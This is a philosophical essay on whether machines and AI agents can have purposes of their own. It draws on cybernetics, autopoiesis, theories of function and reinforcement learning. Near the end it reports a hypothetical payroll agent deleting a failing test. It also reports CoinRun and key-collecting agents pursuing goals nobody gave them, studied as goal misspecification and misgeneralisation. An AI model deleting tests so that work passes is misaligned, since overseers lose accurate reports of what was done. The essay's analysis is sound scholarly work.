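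*Machine wanting* also allows that containment can in principle be virtual, so that an ordinary computer might simulate behaviour driven by wants. A simple case would be a program that finds its way out of a maze by storing, for every square, the number of steps to the exit. From a square marked 7, it moves to a neighbouring square marked 6. If someone puts it on a square marked 9, it works its way down from there. The numbers direct the program as a field would, although they occupy a tiny part of the computer's memory and the program is not physically inside them. McShea thinks goal-direction may work better when the containment is also physical, which could require a new kind of hardware.

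Hume's point is plausible, but it rules out fewer machines than it seems to. Unlike a proof, which consists of propositions, a running computer is a series of physical events, and one of those events can start a motor. McShea says that the thought of a crying baby leads to sympathy because of how the brain works, not because of logic. A computer's next step likewise depends on its circuits and memory contents. Nor does a program have to deduce its aim from facts, because a programmer can put the aim in at the start. So the argument shows at most that a want needs a physical basis, and every computer has some kind of physical basis. Whether it is the right kind depends on McShea's other claim, that wanting requires a nested field.

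### Falling rocks and chess programs

A rock falling down a well and a ball in a bowl both move within a gravitational field. Nagel added conditions to exclude such cases, but Babcock and McShea count them as minimally goal-directed. A ball rolling down a funnel can bounce off bumps and still reach the bottom. They hold that a ball in a tube barely wider than itself is no longer goal-directed, because it has almost no room to stray and so nothing to recover from.

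They see the difference between a ball and a beetle as one of degree. The beetle contains many levels of nested fields, and it has several such systems side by side, for steering, growth, repair and detecting smells. The ball in the bowl has only one level, the ball itself within the gravitational field.

This ranking depends on which levels count. When heat jostles an atom in a steel ball, electrical forces from the neighbouring atoms pull it back into place, which looks very much like an entity in a field. McShea and Babcock say that the ball has no relevant deeper levels, presumably because the atoms' jostling does not help the ball reach the bottom. If so, the degree of goal-directedness depends on what the parts contribute to an end as well as on how deeply they are nested.

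A chess program seems far more goal-directed than a ball, but it has no obvious field around it. It can play from almost any position, and if its opponent spoils one plan, it finds another way to win. *Field goals* (2022), a conference abstract on the theory, proposes asking whether such a system could behave as it does without a larger physical structure to direct it. The abstract concludes that people can imagine goal-directed systems that work without fields, but that the ones they find in the world always seem to use them. The chess program is a good candidate for an exception.

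Virtual containment offers the best reply. A typical chess program gives positions scores that rise towards a win, much as the numbers in the maze fall towards the exit. But there are far too many positions to store a score for each, so the program calculates scores for positions as it searches them. A field is supposed to exist before anything enters it, whereas the program has only a rule for producing a direction on demand. If the rule counts as a field, then fields need not be large or outside the machine, and this greatly weakens the claim that goals come from a thing's surroundings. If the rule does not count, then persistence and plasticity can occur without a field.

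A planning program neither follows a field nor has every movement fixed in advance. It needs information about changes, such as its opponent's latest move, but it computes its own response. The example of the imaginary car with a million sets of instructions leaves out this possibility, because it suggests that a system must do one or the other. Babcock and McShea claim only a regularity, so one exception would not refute them. However, planning programs are common, and they are among the machines to which people most readily attribute goals.

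### What the thing itself contributes

Babcock and McShea accept that fields are necessary for goal-directedness but not sufficient, since most things inside a field do not respond to it. The Milky Way shines on stones as well as beetles, but only the beetles respond, because of something inside them. A critic could therefore say that the beetle's own sensitivity mainly explains its behaviour and that the sky merely triggers it. Alvaro Moreno and Matteo Mossio, who explain agency by an organism's self-maintenance, describe a bacterium's movement towards food in roughly this way, as triggered by a feature of the environment.

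In reply, Babcock and McShea say that the bacterium needs a source of guidance as well as a trigger. A sudden rise in temperature might start it swimming, but only the gradient has more food on one side than on the other. This explains direction well, but it does not follow that the field supplies the goal. Holt's imaginary animal swam towards light because each of its light-sensitive spots worked the fin on the opposite side. If each spot worked the fin on its own side, the animal would swim away from the same light, and its goal would be reversed.

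Babcock and McShea consider a similar case, an organism that moves towards light until a genetic switch makes it move away. They argue that this probably involves two goal-directed systems. In one, the light directs the organism, and in the other, some field within the organism directs the switch. This may well explain what controls the switch, but it gives the light no role in explaining why the organism now avoids it. The goal seems to depend both on the light, which affects where the organism goes, and on the organism's own structure, which determines whether it approaches or avoids the light. This account is still relational, though less externalist than the one Babcock and McShea defend.

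### Guided objects and agents

Babcock and McShea treat human intentions as fields too, although intentions seem to be the clearest case of goals that come from within. Someone who intends to buy bread may start thinking about car keys or take a phone call, and the intention brings their thoughts back to the bread. Babcock and McShea suggest that an intention surrounds the thoughts it directs in the brain, and is larger and slower than they are. Wider fields, such as the smell from a bakery or an advertisement for a sale, direct the intention in turn. Babies as young as six months seem to fear spiders, apparently without having learned to. Babcock and McShea explain this fear by the fields that shaped the developing brain and, further back, by the ecology in which the species evolved.

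If fields direct people as well as rocks, the theory has to explain what makes a person an agent. *Agency as Internal Control* answers that the fields directing an agent are mainly inside it. For example, two swimmers might be moving away from a beach, one carried out to sea by a rip current and the other getting away from some noisy children. The current is outside the first swimmer. The noise is also outside the second swimmer, but it acts through a desire for peace and quiet, and both this desire and the motor centres it directs are parts of the swimmer.

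Babcock and McShea use "control" in Dennett's broad sense, in which A controls B if changes in A reliably show up in B. Controlling something is different from determining it. The movement of a hand may determine how a pair of dice will land, but the thrower has no control over the result. A thing whose behaviour is fully determined can therefore still be an agent, provided that enough of the control is inside it.

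Babcock and McShea's account must also allow a thing to depart from what a field directs, and they call any such departure freedom. A bacterium that bumps into a grain of sand has lateral freedom. When the wind blows a beach ball up a river, two fields overlap, and the wind partly frees the ball from the current. Neither is much like the freedom people usually care about. Autonomous freedom is closer, because its source is inside the thing. The self-driving car has some, since its own sensors and controls make it swerve round a pothole, whatever route it is following.

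On this account, agency comes in degrees. A rock has a negligible amount, a bacterium has some because it controls the flagellum that propels it, and a beetle has more. Babcock and McShea see no reason to restrict agency to living things, and they attribute some to hurricanes because the rotating air directs the eye and the eye wall within the storm.

On this account, an outside field takes away some of a thing's control over itself. This oddly implies that a bacterium wandering aimlessly has more agency than one climbing towards food, and that a beetle that cannot see the sky has more than one walking straight. Babcock and McShea accept this and add that more agency is not always better, since the wandering bacterium starves. But a bacterium seems to reach food by its own action, while a swimmer who drifts out to sea is carried there. Counting both as a loss of control to the surroundings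 obscures this difference.

The payroll agent fits the theory in some ways. The company's written task stays in the record that the language model reads at each step, so it can redirect the work after a command fails or a search leads nowhere. The text acts rather like a field, although any containment is virtual, because the text takes up far less memory than the model. Much of the control over the repair is inside the system, which chooses which files to open and which commands to run. By Babcock and McShea's measure, the system would have more agency with a vague request than with a detailed one, and the most with no task at all.

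## Must a system maintain itself to have purposes of its own?

A software agent without a task may be in full control of itself but has nothing to do, whereas a cat has to eat whether or not it has a task. Jonas thought that needs like this gave animals their goals, and several later theories develop his idea into an account of how living things are organised. On this view, a system has purposes of its own when its activity helps to keep it in existence. Hunting helps to keep a cat alive, but a thermostat would last just as long if the room were freezing.

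### From autopoiesis to closure of constraints

In the early 1970s, the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela coined the word "autopoiesis", from the Greek for "self" and "making", for the organisation they thought all living things share. An autopoietic system is a network of processes that produces its own components, and those components keep the network going and separate it from its surroundings. A cell is autopoietic, but a car factory isn't, because it produces cars rather than its own components.

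Maturana and Varela at first denied that autopoiesis, the process by which a living thing produces itself, gave organisms any purposes. They regarded organisms as machines and thought that talk of ends belonged to an observer's description, since a biologist can say how a cell's processes produce one another without saying what any of them is for. Varela later changed his mind. In *Life after Kant*, published in 2002 after his death, he and Andreas Weber argued that autopoiesis gives living things real purposes.

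Matteo Mossio, Leonardo Bich and Alvaro Moreno have developed this idea into the organisational account, or autonomy theory. They hold that the purpose of a living thing is its continued organisation, because what it does helps to determine whether it exists. A part has a function if it contributes to the organisation that maintains it. A heart pumps blood to its own muscle as well as to the rest of the body, so it is beating today partly because it beat yesterday. This explanation fits Larry Wright's formula that a thing has a function if it is there because of what it does, and it doesn't require future events to cause present ones.

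The account depends on the idea of a constraint, which Maël Montévil and Mossio define relative to a process and a timescale. A thing constrains a process if the process would go differently without it and does not change the thing's relevant features over that timescale. A cell membrane constrains the movement of sodium ions because the ions would spread freely without it and their crossing leaves it unchanged. The sugar that a cell burns also affects what happens, but it is not a constraint because burning uses it up.

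Over longer periods the membrane wears out, and the cell has to replace the fatty molecules in it. Enzymes speed up the reactions that make new ones and come out of each reaction unchanged, so they are constraints too, and the membrane depends on them. The enzymes also depend on the membrane. Jaeger (2023) explains in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry* that proteins take on their working shapes only in closely regulated conditions inside the cell, which the cell maintains by controlling what crosses the membrane.

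A set of constraints is closed if every constraint in it meets two requirements:

- at least one other constraint in the set acts on a process that produces or maintains it
- it acts on a process that produces or maintains at least one other constraint in the set.

This is the precise form of organisational closure. A system can be closed in this sense without being sealed, as with a cell, which needs a constant supply of matter and energy to rebuild its constraints. The requirement is also stricter than that of chemical organisation theory, in which a catalyst counts as maintained as long as nothing in the model uses it up.

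López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026), in *A Matter of Time*, stress that constraints act, decay and regenerate at different speeds. An enzyme may act in a fraction of a second and last for hours or days. If half the copies of an enzyme broke down every day and the cell stopped making it, fewer than 1 in 100 would remain after a week. A living thing is precarious in the sense that the structures that keep it going would soon disappear if it stopped replacing them.

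### Three conditions for agency

A cell in a rich broth could produce itself without doing much about its surroundings. Ezequiel Di Paolo pointed out in 2005 that such a cell might be unable to cope if conditions changed. He added a requirement of adaptivity, the capacity to respond to a drift towards the limits of survival before reaching them. Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde build this into a general definition in *Defining Agency*. They argue that an agent must meet three conditions: individuality, interactional asymmetry and normativity.

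Individuality means that the system distinguishes itself from its surroundings. A desk, a lamp and a computer make up a "workplace" only because somebody finds it useful to group them. If every individual needed an observer to pick it out, each observer would need another observer, and so on without end. This regress shows that some individuals do not depend on observers, but not that all such individuals produce themselves. A stone on a beach is separate from its neighbours no matter who is looking. Barandiaran and colleagues would answer that physical forces can hold parts together without settling what belongs to the system. The physics of a clock, for instance, does not determine whether its winding key is part of it.

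Interactional asymmetry means that the system is a source of activity and doesn't merely undergo what happens to it. Barandiaran and colleagues first consider defining this by energy, as the 1943 paper did, but a gliding bird uses the wind's energy and still seems to be acting. Statistics about whether the system influences its environment or the reverse don't work well either, because someone who dives off a cliff and someone who falls off follow nearly the same path, and gravity dominates both.

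Their solution is to look at who changes the terms of the interaction. Let S be the state of the agent, E the state of its environment, and Q the conditions that determine how they affect each other. Then

rate of change of S = F(S, E), given Q

rate of change of E = G(S, E), given Q

change in p = H(S), over a period T,

where p is one or more of the conditions in Q. The first two equations treat the agent and the environment alike, and only the last gives the agent a special role. The diver's muscles remove the support of the cliff, and after that gravity does the rest. The bird does something similar when it tilts a wing.

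Barandiaran and colleagues admit that it is often up to the modeller whether to treat something as a condition of the interaction or as a variable within it. If so, the definition again depends on an observer, at least for this requirement.

Normativity means the system regulates its activity by a standard of its own, so that it can succeed or fail. The tremors of Parkinson's disease come from the patient's own body, but they are not actions because they do not respond to any norm. When a cat warms her kitten, the norm comes from the kitten's need to stay warm, but the mother does the regulating, so the warming is not the kitten's action. A bacterium that swims towards food meets all three conditions, because it produces itself, it changes its own movement, and the change helps it survive.

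In the full definition, an agent is a network of processes in which each process depends on at least one other, supports at least one other, and would run down in isolation. The network must also change its interaction with the environment in ways that help maintain some of those processes. The definition contains no reference to chemistry or life, and Barandiaran and colleagues allow that the processes might be patterns of brain activity, habits or social practices.

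### Purposes that belong to an individual

The organisational account combines elements of the relational and entity-based views. It explains a cell's purposes by relations among its parts, such as the mutual dependence of its membrane and enzymes. No molecule in the cell has these purposes, and a cell that has just died contains nearly the same molecules in nearly the same places. But these relations also produce an individual, and the purposes belong to that individual. Barandiaran and colleagues quote Jonas's remark that an organism's identity is "owned by, not loaned to its subject".

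An Aristotelian can agree with the organisational account that a cat has purposes because of what it is, but thinks the cat's nature explains what its parts do. On the organisational account, the explanation starts with the parts, since the cat is a single thing only because of what they keep doing for one another.

The organisational account also offers a way to resolve the argument between Jonas and the cyberneticians. Jonas doubted that connecting a sensor to a steering mechanism could create a purpose. A defender of the account can share his doubt about the torpedo, whose parts are connected but do not make one another, and still hold that a different kind of organisation creates purposes.

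Relations with the surroundings matter too, although they play a different role from the one they have in field theory. Sugar is food for a bacterium only because the bacterium's metabolism can use it. We can predict from the sugar gradient which way the bacterium will swim, but swimming that way is a success because the bacterium needs sugar.

### A thermostat, a server and a robot

Three machines show how demanding the conditions are: a thermostat, a server that restarts its programs when they crash, and a robot that drives to a charging point when its battery is low.

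| | Closure of constraints | Individuality | Interactional asymmetry | Normativity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | No: sensor and switch do not rebuild each other | Fails | Arguably meets it, by switching the furnace | Fails: the householder sets the standard |
| Server | At most among its running programs | Fails for the machine; doubtful for the programs | Meets it if it limits incoming requests | Fails: its owner wants it available |
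| Robot | No: charging replaces energy, not parts | Fails | Meets it, by changing course | Comes close, but a flat battery does not damage its organisation |
| Bacterium | Yes | Meets it | Meets it | Meets it |

Strictly speaking, a system that fails the individuality condition also fails the others, because there is no individual for the activity or the norm to belong to. Barandiaran and colleagues think people usually call robots agents only because their parts move together and their performance suits a designer or observer. Considering the conditions separately is still useful because the machines fall short by different amounts.

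The robot comes closest to having something at stake. If it doesn't reach the charger, it stops, so a low battery threatens its continued running, whereas a cold room doesn't threaten a thermostat's. But a robot with a flat battery is still intact. A starving cat breaks down, because food supplies the material to replace its parts as well as the energy to move them, while electricity supplies the robot only with energy.

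The server is a harder case than it looks, because it can run two programs that restart each other. Chemical organisation theory already counts such a pair as an organisation. Suppose each program gradually runs out of memory and would fail within a day if the other didn't restart it. Each affects the other's restart without being changed by it, so each is a constraint on the other's production, and the pair meets the definition of closure, taken literally. If the programs also close less important programs when memory is short, they regulate their surroundings in a way that keeps them running.

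A defender can reply that the programs restart from files they didn't write, on a processor they don't maintain. López-Díaz and Gershenson make a similar point about viruses, which take part in lifelike processes inside a host but cannot regenerate all the constraints they need. The reply is good, but organisms also rely on constraints they did not make. A hermit crab, for example, lives in a shell that a snail built. The crab seems different from the pair of programs because it rebuilds nearly all of its own working structure and they rebuild very little of theirs, which makes the case against the server a matter of degree.

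### Jaeger's case against artificial agents

Jaeger goes much further, arguing that AI "agents" are not agents and that no purely algorithmic system could become one, even inside a robot. He wants to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "algorithmic mimicry".

Jaeger's central argument is about autopoiesis, the process by which a living system produces and maintains itself. An organism's main goal is to stay alive, and nobody gave it that goal. An algorithm's goals come from the people who supply its instructions, data and objective, even if very indirectly. A language model may find patterns in text that no human could find, but it does so because people set it the task of completing text. On Jaeger's view, making the model bigger will not make it an agent, because agency depends on how a system is organised.

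Jaeger connects this with the way engineers separate software from hardware, so that one machine can run many programs and one program can run on many machines. A cell has no such separation. Its genes code for the enzymes that read them, and those enzymes work only once they have folded into shape, which requires conditions that the whole cell maintains.

Jaeger also argues that algorithms live in a "small world", where every problem is already defined, whereas organisms live in a "large world" and have to work out what is relevant from scarce and ambiguous information. In 2023, he saw no realistic prospect of algorithms dealing with ambiguous and ill-defined situations any time soon. But software agents now take vague requests, find the relevant files among thousands, and change their approach when they discover they have misunderstood the problem. Jaeger could say that their world is still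 small because computers represent everything in it formally, but then living in a small world puts little limit on what an algorithm can do.

The argument about autopoiesis does not depend on what AI can do. Jaeger even accepts that a program can imitate self-production. The mathematician John von Neumann showed how a pattern could reproduce itself in a cellular automaton, a grid of squares that change according to fixed rules. But Jaeger thinks it extremely unlikely that even a self-producing simulation would be alive. When a real cell dies, it loses its organisation, but its atoms are unharmed. A simulated cell also loses its organisation when it dies, so the fact that the computer's chips are unharmed is not enough to support Jaeger's view.

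A real cell's organisation maintains itself. When a computer simulates a cell, the memory hardware preserves whatever pattern it contains, storing the numbers for a dead cell as reliably as those for a live one.

Jaeger says Jonas's point about switching machines off also applies to algorithms, because people can save, erase and reload them without affecting how well they work. But clinics freeze human embryos for years and then thaw them, so being able to pause does not rule out a system having purposes of its own. A better claim is that an organism, unlike a program, has to keep rebuilding itself whenever it is active.

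Jaeger's conclusion about algorithms also does not automatically apply to machines. He defines an algorithm as a sequence of precisely defined operations. Such a sequence cannot maintain itself, just as a genome written out in a book cannot. But a running computer is a physical thing, so we can still ask whether a machine containing it could maintain itself.

Jaeger thinks the system would have to generate its own hardware according to its own goals. That would require an architecture capable of agency, a kind of computing that doesn't strictly separate software from hardware, and much more adaptable materials. He doubts anyone will achieve this soon, if at all, and thinks true artificial general intelligence is more likely to come from a biological laboratory.

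### Is closure all or nothing?

Bishop and Nasuto's *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) is mainly about consciousness, but it also discusses what a robot would need to have a stake in its own existence. Bishop and Nasuto call ordinary robots "tin-can" robots and consider them only weakly embodied, because engineers produced and connected the body, sensors and controller. A strongly embodied system would produce and sustain all of these through its own activity.

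Bishop and Nasuto argue that living parts are not enough to give a system purposes of its own. Nasuto and colleagues grew a network of rat neurons on an array of electrodes and connected it to a wheeled robot. The neurons received signals from the robot's sensors and sent commands to its motors, but Bishop and Nasuto report that the system showed no evidence of agency of its own.

This result is hard to interpret, because they do not say what evidence of agency such a small system might have shown. But the experiment's setup supports their point quite well. Laboratory staff have to feed neurons in a dish, and can do so whether or not the robot hits a wall. The neurons maintain themselves and control the robot, but controlling the robot doesn't help maintain them.

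Bishop and Nasuto also draw on the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen, who held that organisms are "closed to efficient causation", meaning that an organism produces whatever brings about the changes within it. Rosen's student Aloisius Louie proved that a system has this closure either completely or not at all. Bishop and Nasuto conclude that adding mechanical parts one at a time can never produce it, and compare this to trying to reach the Moon by stacking bricks.

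That conclusion does not follow from closure being all or nothing. A ring of people holding hands is either closed or open, but an open one can close when one more person joins. Life presumably began when ordinary chemistry crossed whatever threshold there is. If so, physical steps can cross it, though it may be very hard to cross on purpose. Bishop and Nasuto themselves allow that something non-biological could have the right organisation.

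López-Díaz and Gershenson are also more cautious about the threshold. They treat closure as a hypothesis about a particular system at a particular scale, and propose testing it by interrupting a constraint and seeing whether the system restores it. For example, someone could remove a wheel from the robot. If it is an ordinary robot, an engineer will have to replace the wheel, whereas many lizards can regrow a lost tail.

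### Machines that build themselves

If closure can come from non-living parts, the remaining barrier is engineering. López-Díaz and Gershenson take this view. They describe their theory as setting strict requirements for how a system is organised, but not for what it is made of. They say a language model alone does not meet these requirements, because it does not make or maintain its hardware, its energy supply or the standards by which it operates. However, the model could be one component of a larger system that did, in which case the larger system would be the agent.

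Self-repair would not be enough for them either. They distinguish autonomy, in which a system regenerates its own constraints, from goal-directedness, which requires the system to favour states that help it continue. Agency also requires the system to anticipate what may happen and adjust how it interacts with its surroundings accordingly, using an internal organisation that it maintains itself.

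Existing artificial systems meet these demands only in part. López-Díaz and Gershenson discuss polymer bubbles that grow and reproduce without biological components. The bubbles reorganise their own material, but nothing suggests that they anticipate anything. Xenobots, which researchers build from living cells, organise themselves better, but much of this ability comes from the cells. Nobody has yet built a fully autonomous cell from scratch, even using biological materials.

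We can imagine machines made of metal and silicon becoming self-maintaining gradually. A robot with a 3D printer could replace its own plastic wheels and some of the printer's parts. A group of robots could make motors for one another. Computer chips would be much harder to make, because they require specialised factories and very pure materials. But if robots ran the mines, power stations and chip factories, and these in turn produced new robots, the constraints would maintain one another.

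The individual in this case might be the whole industrial system. A single robot would be more like one of its cells, and a program running on the robot more like a gene. So even if the engineering succeeded, it might not give purposes to what people now call AI agents. López-Díaz and Gershenson add that a factory can build robots without being autonomous itself. To be autonomous, a system must produce things that help maintain it.

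Barandiaran and colleagues suggest another route, which does not require a machine to make its own hardware. They think behaviour might be organised so that it maintains itself, as habits do. Suppose a robot has many habits, each of which fades unless used and leads the robot into situations where it uses the others. The habits would depend on one another even though engineers built the body. The robot might then act to preserve its pattern of behaviour, and Barandiaran and colleagues see this as an opportunity for robotics to model agency in a strong sense.

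A set of fading habits is much easier to build than a metal cell. But if it is enough for a system to have purposes of its own, the pair of programs that restart each other may be enough too. A defender of the organisational account has to choose between a strict version that excludes nearly every machine and a looser one that includes some very simple programs.

### What survival leaves out

The account also has trouble with living things. Nahas finds three problems for the autonomy theory, concerning action, artefact function and normativity. He thinks the theory takes too narrow a view of what purposes explain because it concentrates on the physical basis of purpose.

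Much purposeful action does nothing for survival. Pacific salmon swim upstream, spawn and die, and people climb dangerous mountains for pleasure. Supporters of the theory can accept that some purposes are unconnected to self-maintenance, but this gives up much of the theory. Or they can argue that every purposeful action helps to maintain something that maintains itself, such as a lineage or a habit. This argument fits smoking fairly well, since the habit keeps itself going while it damages the body. But on this view one person can have several conflicting sets of ends, and it is unclear which are the person's own.

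Artefacts raise a different problem. Cutting gradually blunts a knife rather than maintaining it, so the knife's function has to come from the people who use it. If their only ultimate purpose is to stay alive, the function of a violin is hard to explain. Nahas's own account allows any goal an agent may have. On his account, a statement about function explains why something takes part in a goal-directed activity and so contributes to an agent's goal.

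A cat will die if it does not eat, but saying that it ought to eat adds a normative claim to that fact. A tumour also needs a blood supply to keep growing, but few people would say that it ought to have one. Survival is also a crude standard, because a violinist who plays out of tune fails at what she is trying to do without coming any closer to death.

The rival ecological account, developed by the philosopher Denis Walsh and others, starts from the observable behavior of organisms. An agent pursues goals by responding to the opportunities and obstacles in its surroundings with whatever means it has. A goal explains an action by showing why the action was a suitable means to it, and supporters hold that this explanation is not causal. Nahas builds on this account by describing agents as systems that pursue a way of life, which unites many separate goals over a life cycle. Spawning and dying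 then make sense as part of a salmon's way of life, although they do not help the salmon survive.

The ecological account can therefore explain more kinds of action, but Nahas acknowledges that it may not be clear enough which systems it applies to. The payroll agent, for example, responds very flexibly to obstacles and opportunities. If that is enough, it is an agent even though it does nothing to maintain itself. Nahas's idea of a way of life would probably exclude it, because the repair is unconnected to whatever the model does next. An agent that coordinated many projects over several years would be harder to exclude on those grounds, though Nahas could still object that the projects belonged to the company that assigned them.

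## Are a computer's goals only those of its makers and users?

The company told the payroll agent what to do, and engineers trained the model to carry out such requests, so it is natural to conclude that the goal is theirs and the machine only works on it. Popa defends a version of this view in *Human Goals are Constitutive of Agency in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. Popa accepts that some AI systems can reach a goal in conditions nobody described to them in advance, and grants them a minimal kind of agency, but argues that the goal belongs to the people who designed and approved the system.

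Popa's main example is a program that monitors its user's mental health. Suppose it receives an ambiguous message, overestimates the risk of self-harm and suggests a helpline. It may have learned that such messages are warning signs. But overestimating the risk makes sense only because the designers want people to seek help. The program can set sub-goals, but they serve an end that somebody else chose.

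On Popa's account, animals differ from computers because survival and reproduction are goals that come from their biology. Even synthetic organisms that could reproduce would do so for human ends, for example because scientists found it cheaper than making each generation from scratch. Popa takes the minimal notion of agency from Barandiaran and colleagues, but drops their requirement that the norm be the system's own when applying it to machines.

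That last case shows a weakness in the argument. Farmers breed sheep because they want wool, but a sheep looking for grass is not pursuing the farmer's goal. Popa could answer that sheep inherited their appetite from wild ancestors, whereas a synthetic organism would get everything from the laboratory. But that answer still assumes that a goal always belongs only to whoever had it first. A girl may take up the violin only because her parents want her to, but later come to want to play it herself.

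Ferreira (2026) argues in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* that an agent's autonomy depends on whether it acts under a mandate, not on where its goals came from. An agent has a mandate when someone has authorised it to act on their behalf and can revoke that authorisation. A program that learns a game by playing against itself is autonomous because it has no mandate, while a coding agent working for a developer is not autonomous. This usefully describes authority, but it doesn't quite settle whose goal it is, since an employee also acts under a mandate and may want the job done as much as the employer does.

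### What a system is for and what it does

The British cyberneticist Gordon Pask distinguished a goal set for a system from a goal of the system. For example, the goal set for a thermostat is to keep the householder comfortable, while the thermostat's own goal, if it has one, is to keep the room at 20 degrees. Pask's distinction is close to Jonas's distinction between serving a purpose and having one, but Pask's leaves open whether a machine can have a goal of its own.

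Stafford Beer, a management consultant and cyberneticist, held that "the purpose of a system is what it does". He was arguing against people who infer a system's purpose from the good intentions of those who design or run it. One of his examples was a car company that moved spare parts between repair shops so slowly that his car broke down in new ways while he waited. He speculated that the system might help the company tie up less money in parts, but for a customer it was a system for not supplying them.

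Beer's rule that a system's purpose is what it does helps correct wishful thinking. Taken literally, though, it makes malfunction impossible, since a thermostat with a broken sensor would have the purpose of letting the house freeze. It also counts every effect as a purpose, yet the payroll agent doesn't run in order to use electricity or fill a disk with logs. Beer saw some of this. He joked that the railway near his home in Wales existed to discourage him from travelling by train, and he concluded that an observer imputes purpose to a system. His rule therefore makes purpose depend on the observer instead of the maker.

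### Functions from the past

Historical theories of function try to identify which of a thing's effects are its functions without relying on its maker or an observer. Larry Wright defined a thing's function as the effect that explains why the thing is there. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, cites the well-known counterexample of a leak in a gas hose that persists because the gas poisons anyone who tries to repair it. Poisoning people explains why the leak is still there, but it is not the leak's function.

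Ruth Millikan and others have a narrower theory that excludes the leak. Roughly, a thing's function is what earlier things of its kind did that explains why the kind kept being reproduced. Hearts have the function of pumping blood because earlier hearts did so and their owners had offspring. A damaged heart keeps this function, since damage does not change its ancestry, but the leak has no ancestors and so no function. Purpose on this theory is still relational, but it depends on a thing's history, so even a complete description of the present heart would not include its purpose.

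Biologists had a related worry about purposive language. Colin Pittendrigh coined "teleonomy" in 1958 so that they could say a turtle came ashore to lay its eggs without implying that a future event caused it to come. Ernst Mayr then restricted the word to systems "operating on the basis of a program of coded information". In his 1974 example, the wood thrush migrates in autumn in order to escape bad weather and a shortage of food. Replacing "in order to escape" with "and thereby escapes" would remove the information that a program governs the migration. Natural selection produced that program, but Mayr denied that selection itself had a goal.

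Computers fit Mayr's definition, but so does a program stuck in an endless loop, since it also operates on coded information. The definition therefore needs a further account of which programs have a goal. Popa could accept that an ordinary program is teleonomic, since a programmer wrote it with a goal in mind. Trained networks are harder to explain this way, because nobody writes their settings.

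### Does training give a network functions?

A neural network's weights are numbers that determine what output it gives for each input. Butlin discusses AlexNet, a network from 2012 that sorts images into 1,000 categories. In training, AlexNet receives an image and assigns a probability to each category. The training program compares these probabilities with the correct label and adjusts the weights to make the right answer more likely. After many images, the network has its current weights because of the outputs that earlier, similar weights produced.

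Butlin follows the philosopher Nicholas Shea, who counts learning from feedback alongside natural selection as a source of functions. In both cases past effects explain the present structure, so it is hard to see why it should matter that selection works on a population while training usually alters one network in small calculated steps. It matters more that people chose the labels, because this gives AlexNet's function two sources, its training history and its designers' intentions. These coincide as long as training rewards what the designers meant.

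Something can have a function without having a goal. AlexNet's function is to classify images and a heart's is to pump blood, but Butlin denies that either pursues anything. Labeling a picture "panda" has no effect on which picture AlexNet receives next, so it cannot learn to give one answer for the sake of what will follow.

In reinforcement learning, by contrast, a system acts, receives a number called a reward, and finds itself in a new situation that depends partly on what it did. One common method, Q-learning, keeps an estimate Q of how much reward will follow from each action in each situation. After an action, it corrects the estimate in the direction of

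R + γQ′ − Q,

where R is the immediate reward, Q′ is the estimate for the best action in the new situation, and γ is a number that discounts later rewards.

Suppose a game offers two doors. The left door gives 2 points and ends the game. The right door gives no points but leads to a lever that gives 10. Every estimate starts at 0, γ is 0.9, and the system corrects the whole error each time. The first time the system goes through the right door, its estimate for that door stays at 0, and its estimate for the lever then rises to 10. The second time, the error for the door is 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9, so the door's estimate rises to 9. The system will now favor the right door, although the door itself gives no points.

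Butlin calls such behaviour instrumental and treats it as what defines agency. In his view, an agent must produce some of its outputs selectively, through a process that includes learning and is sensitive to how outputs lead to later inputs and rewards. His account is a stricter version of a theory by the philosopher Fred Dretske, who required only a learned response to some feature of the environment. Butlin objects that AlexNet would be an agent under Dretske's theory.

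Since agency then depends on history, Butlin accepts the odd consequence that an exact copy of an agent's behavior may not come from an agent. Engineers could record what a game-playing agent does in every situation and train a second network to copy it, using the method that trained AlexNet. Even if the second network played exactly as the original does, Butlin would not count it as an agent. There is some reason for this, because the copy was trained to match a record and not to win. But the record contains those moves because they led to rewards for the original, so the rewards still help to explain what the copy does. The question has some practical importance because developers often train one language model on the outputs of another.

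### The coin at the end of the level

A trained system's goal can differ from its function. The standard example comes from a simple video game called CoinRun. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to run and jump through levels full of enemies and obstacles. The agent earned 10 points for reaching a coin and none for anything else. It trained for 200 million time steps on 100,000 computer-generated levels, and the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent still dodged the obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

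Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *CoinRun* with a different scoring method. Their agent got the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels, while a policy that chose at random between moving right, jumping right and moving down to the right got it in 55.50%. The trained agent therefore seems to have run into most of its coins on the way. In one level it kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in view behind it.

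The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) distinguishes goal misspecification, where the stated goal is an imperfect stand-in for the intended one, from goal misgeneralisation, where a system draws the wrong general lesson from its training. When the payroll agent deletes a failing test, the goal was misspecified, because the request was about tests instead of wages. The CoinRun designers rewarded exactly what they wanted, so the failure there was misgeneralisation.

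In Pask's terms, the goal set for the agent was to reach the coin, but the goal of the agent was something like getting as far right as possible, which nobody had given it. Yet its behaviour was persistent and plastic: it got past enemies and reached the end of levels it had never seen. This is a problem for the claim that a machine's goals are only those of its makers.

Popa can reply that running right was a sub-goal on the way to the coin and that the agent malfunctioned. Another experiment by Langosco and colleagues makes this reply harder to defend. An agent earned rewards for opening chests, and each chest needed a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so keys were worth collecting whenever possible. When the researchers reversed the proportions, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it could use only half of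 them. It had learned to collect keys as a means of opening chests, but it kept collecting them when extra keys no longer helped. Langosco and colleagues compare this with human evolution, which favoured having descendants but produced people who care more about food and love.

The charge of malfunction is still partly right. The weights survived training because they led the agent to the coin, so on a historical theory their function is to get the coin, and they fail at this when it is moved. But running right also led to the coin in every training level, so the researchers could not tell from the training history alone which of the two the agent would pursue when the coin was elsewhere, and they had to move it to find out.

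Even "running right" may be too simple a description of the agent's goal. One part of the network chose moves, and another, the critic, estimated future reward. The critic's estimates were highest near the end of the level, whether or not a coin was visible. But when the researchers made the end wall passable, the agent ran through it all 114 times it got there, leaving the place the critic rated most highly. The two parts had learned different things, so "the agent's goal" is a summary of where its moves tended to take it.

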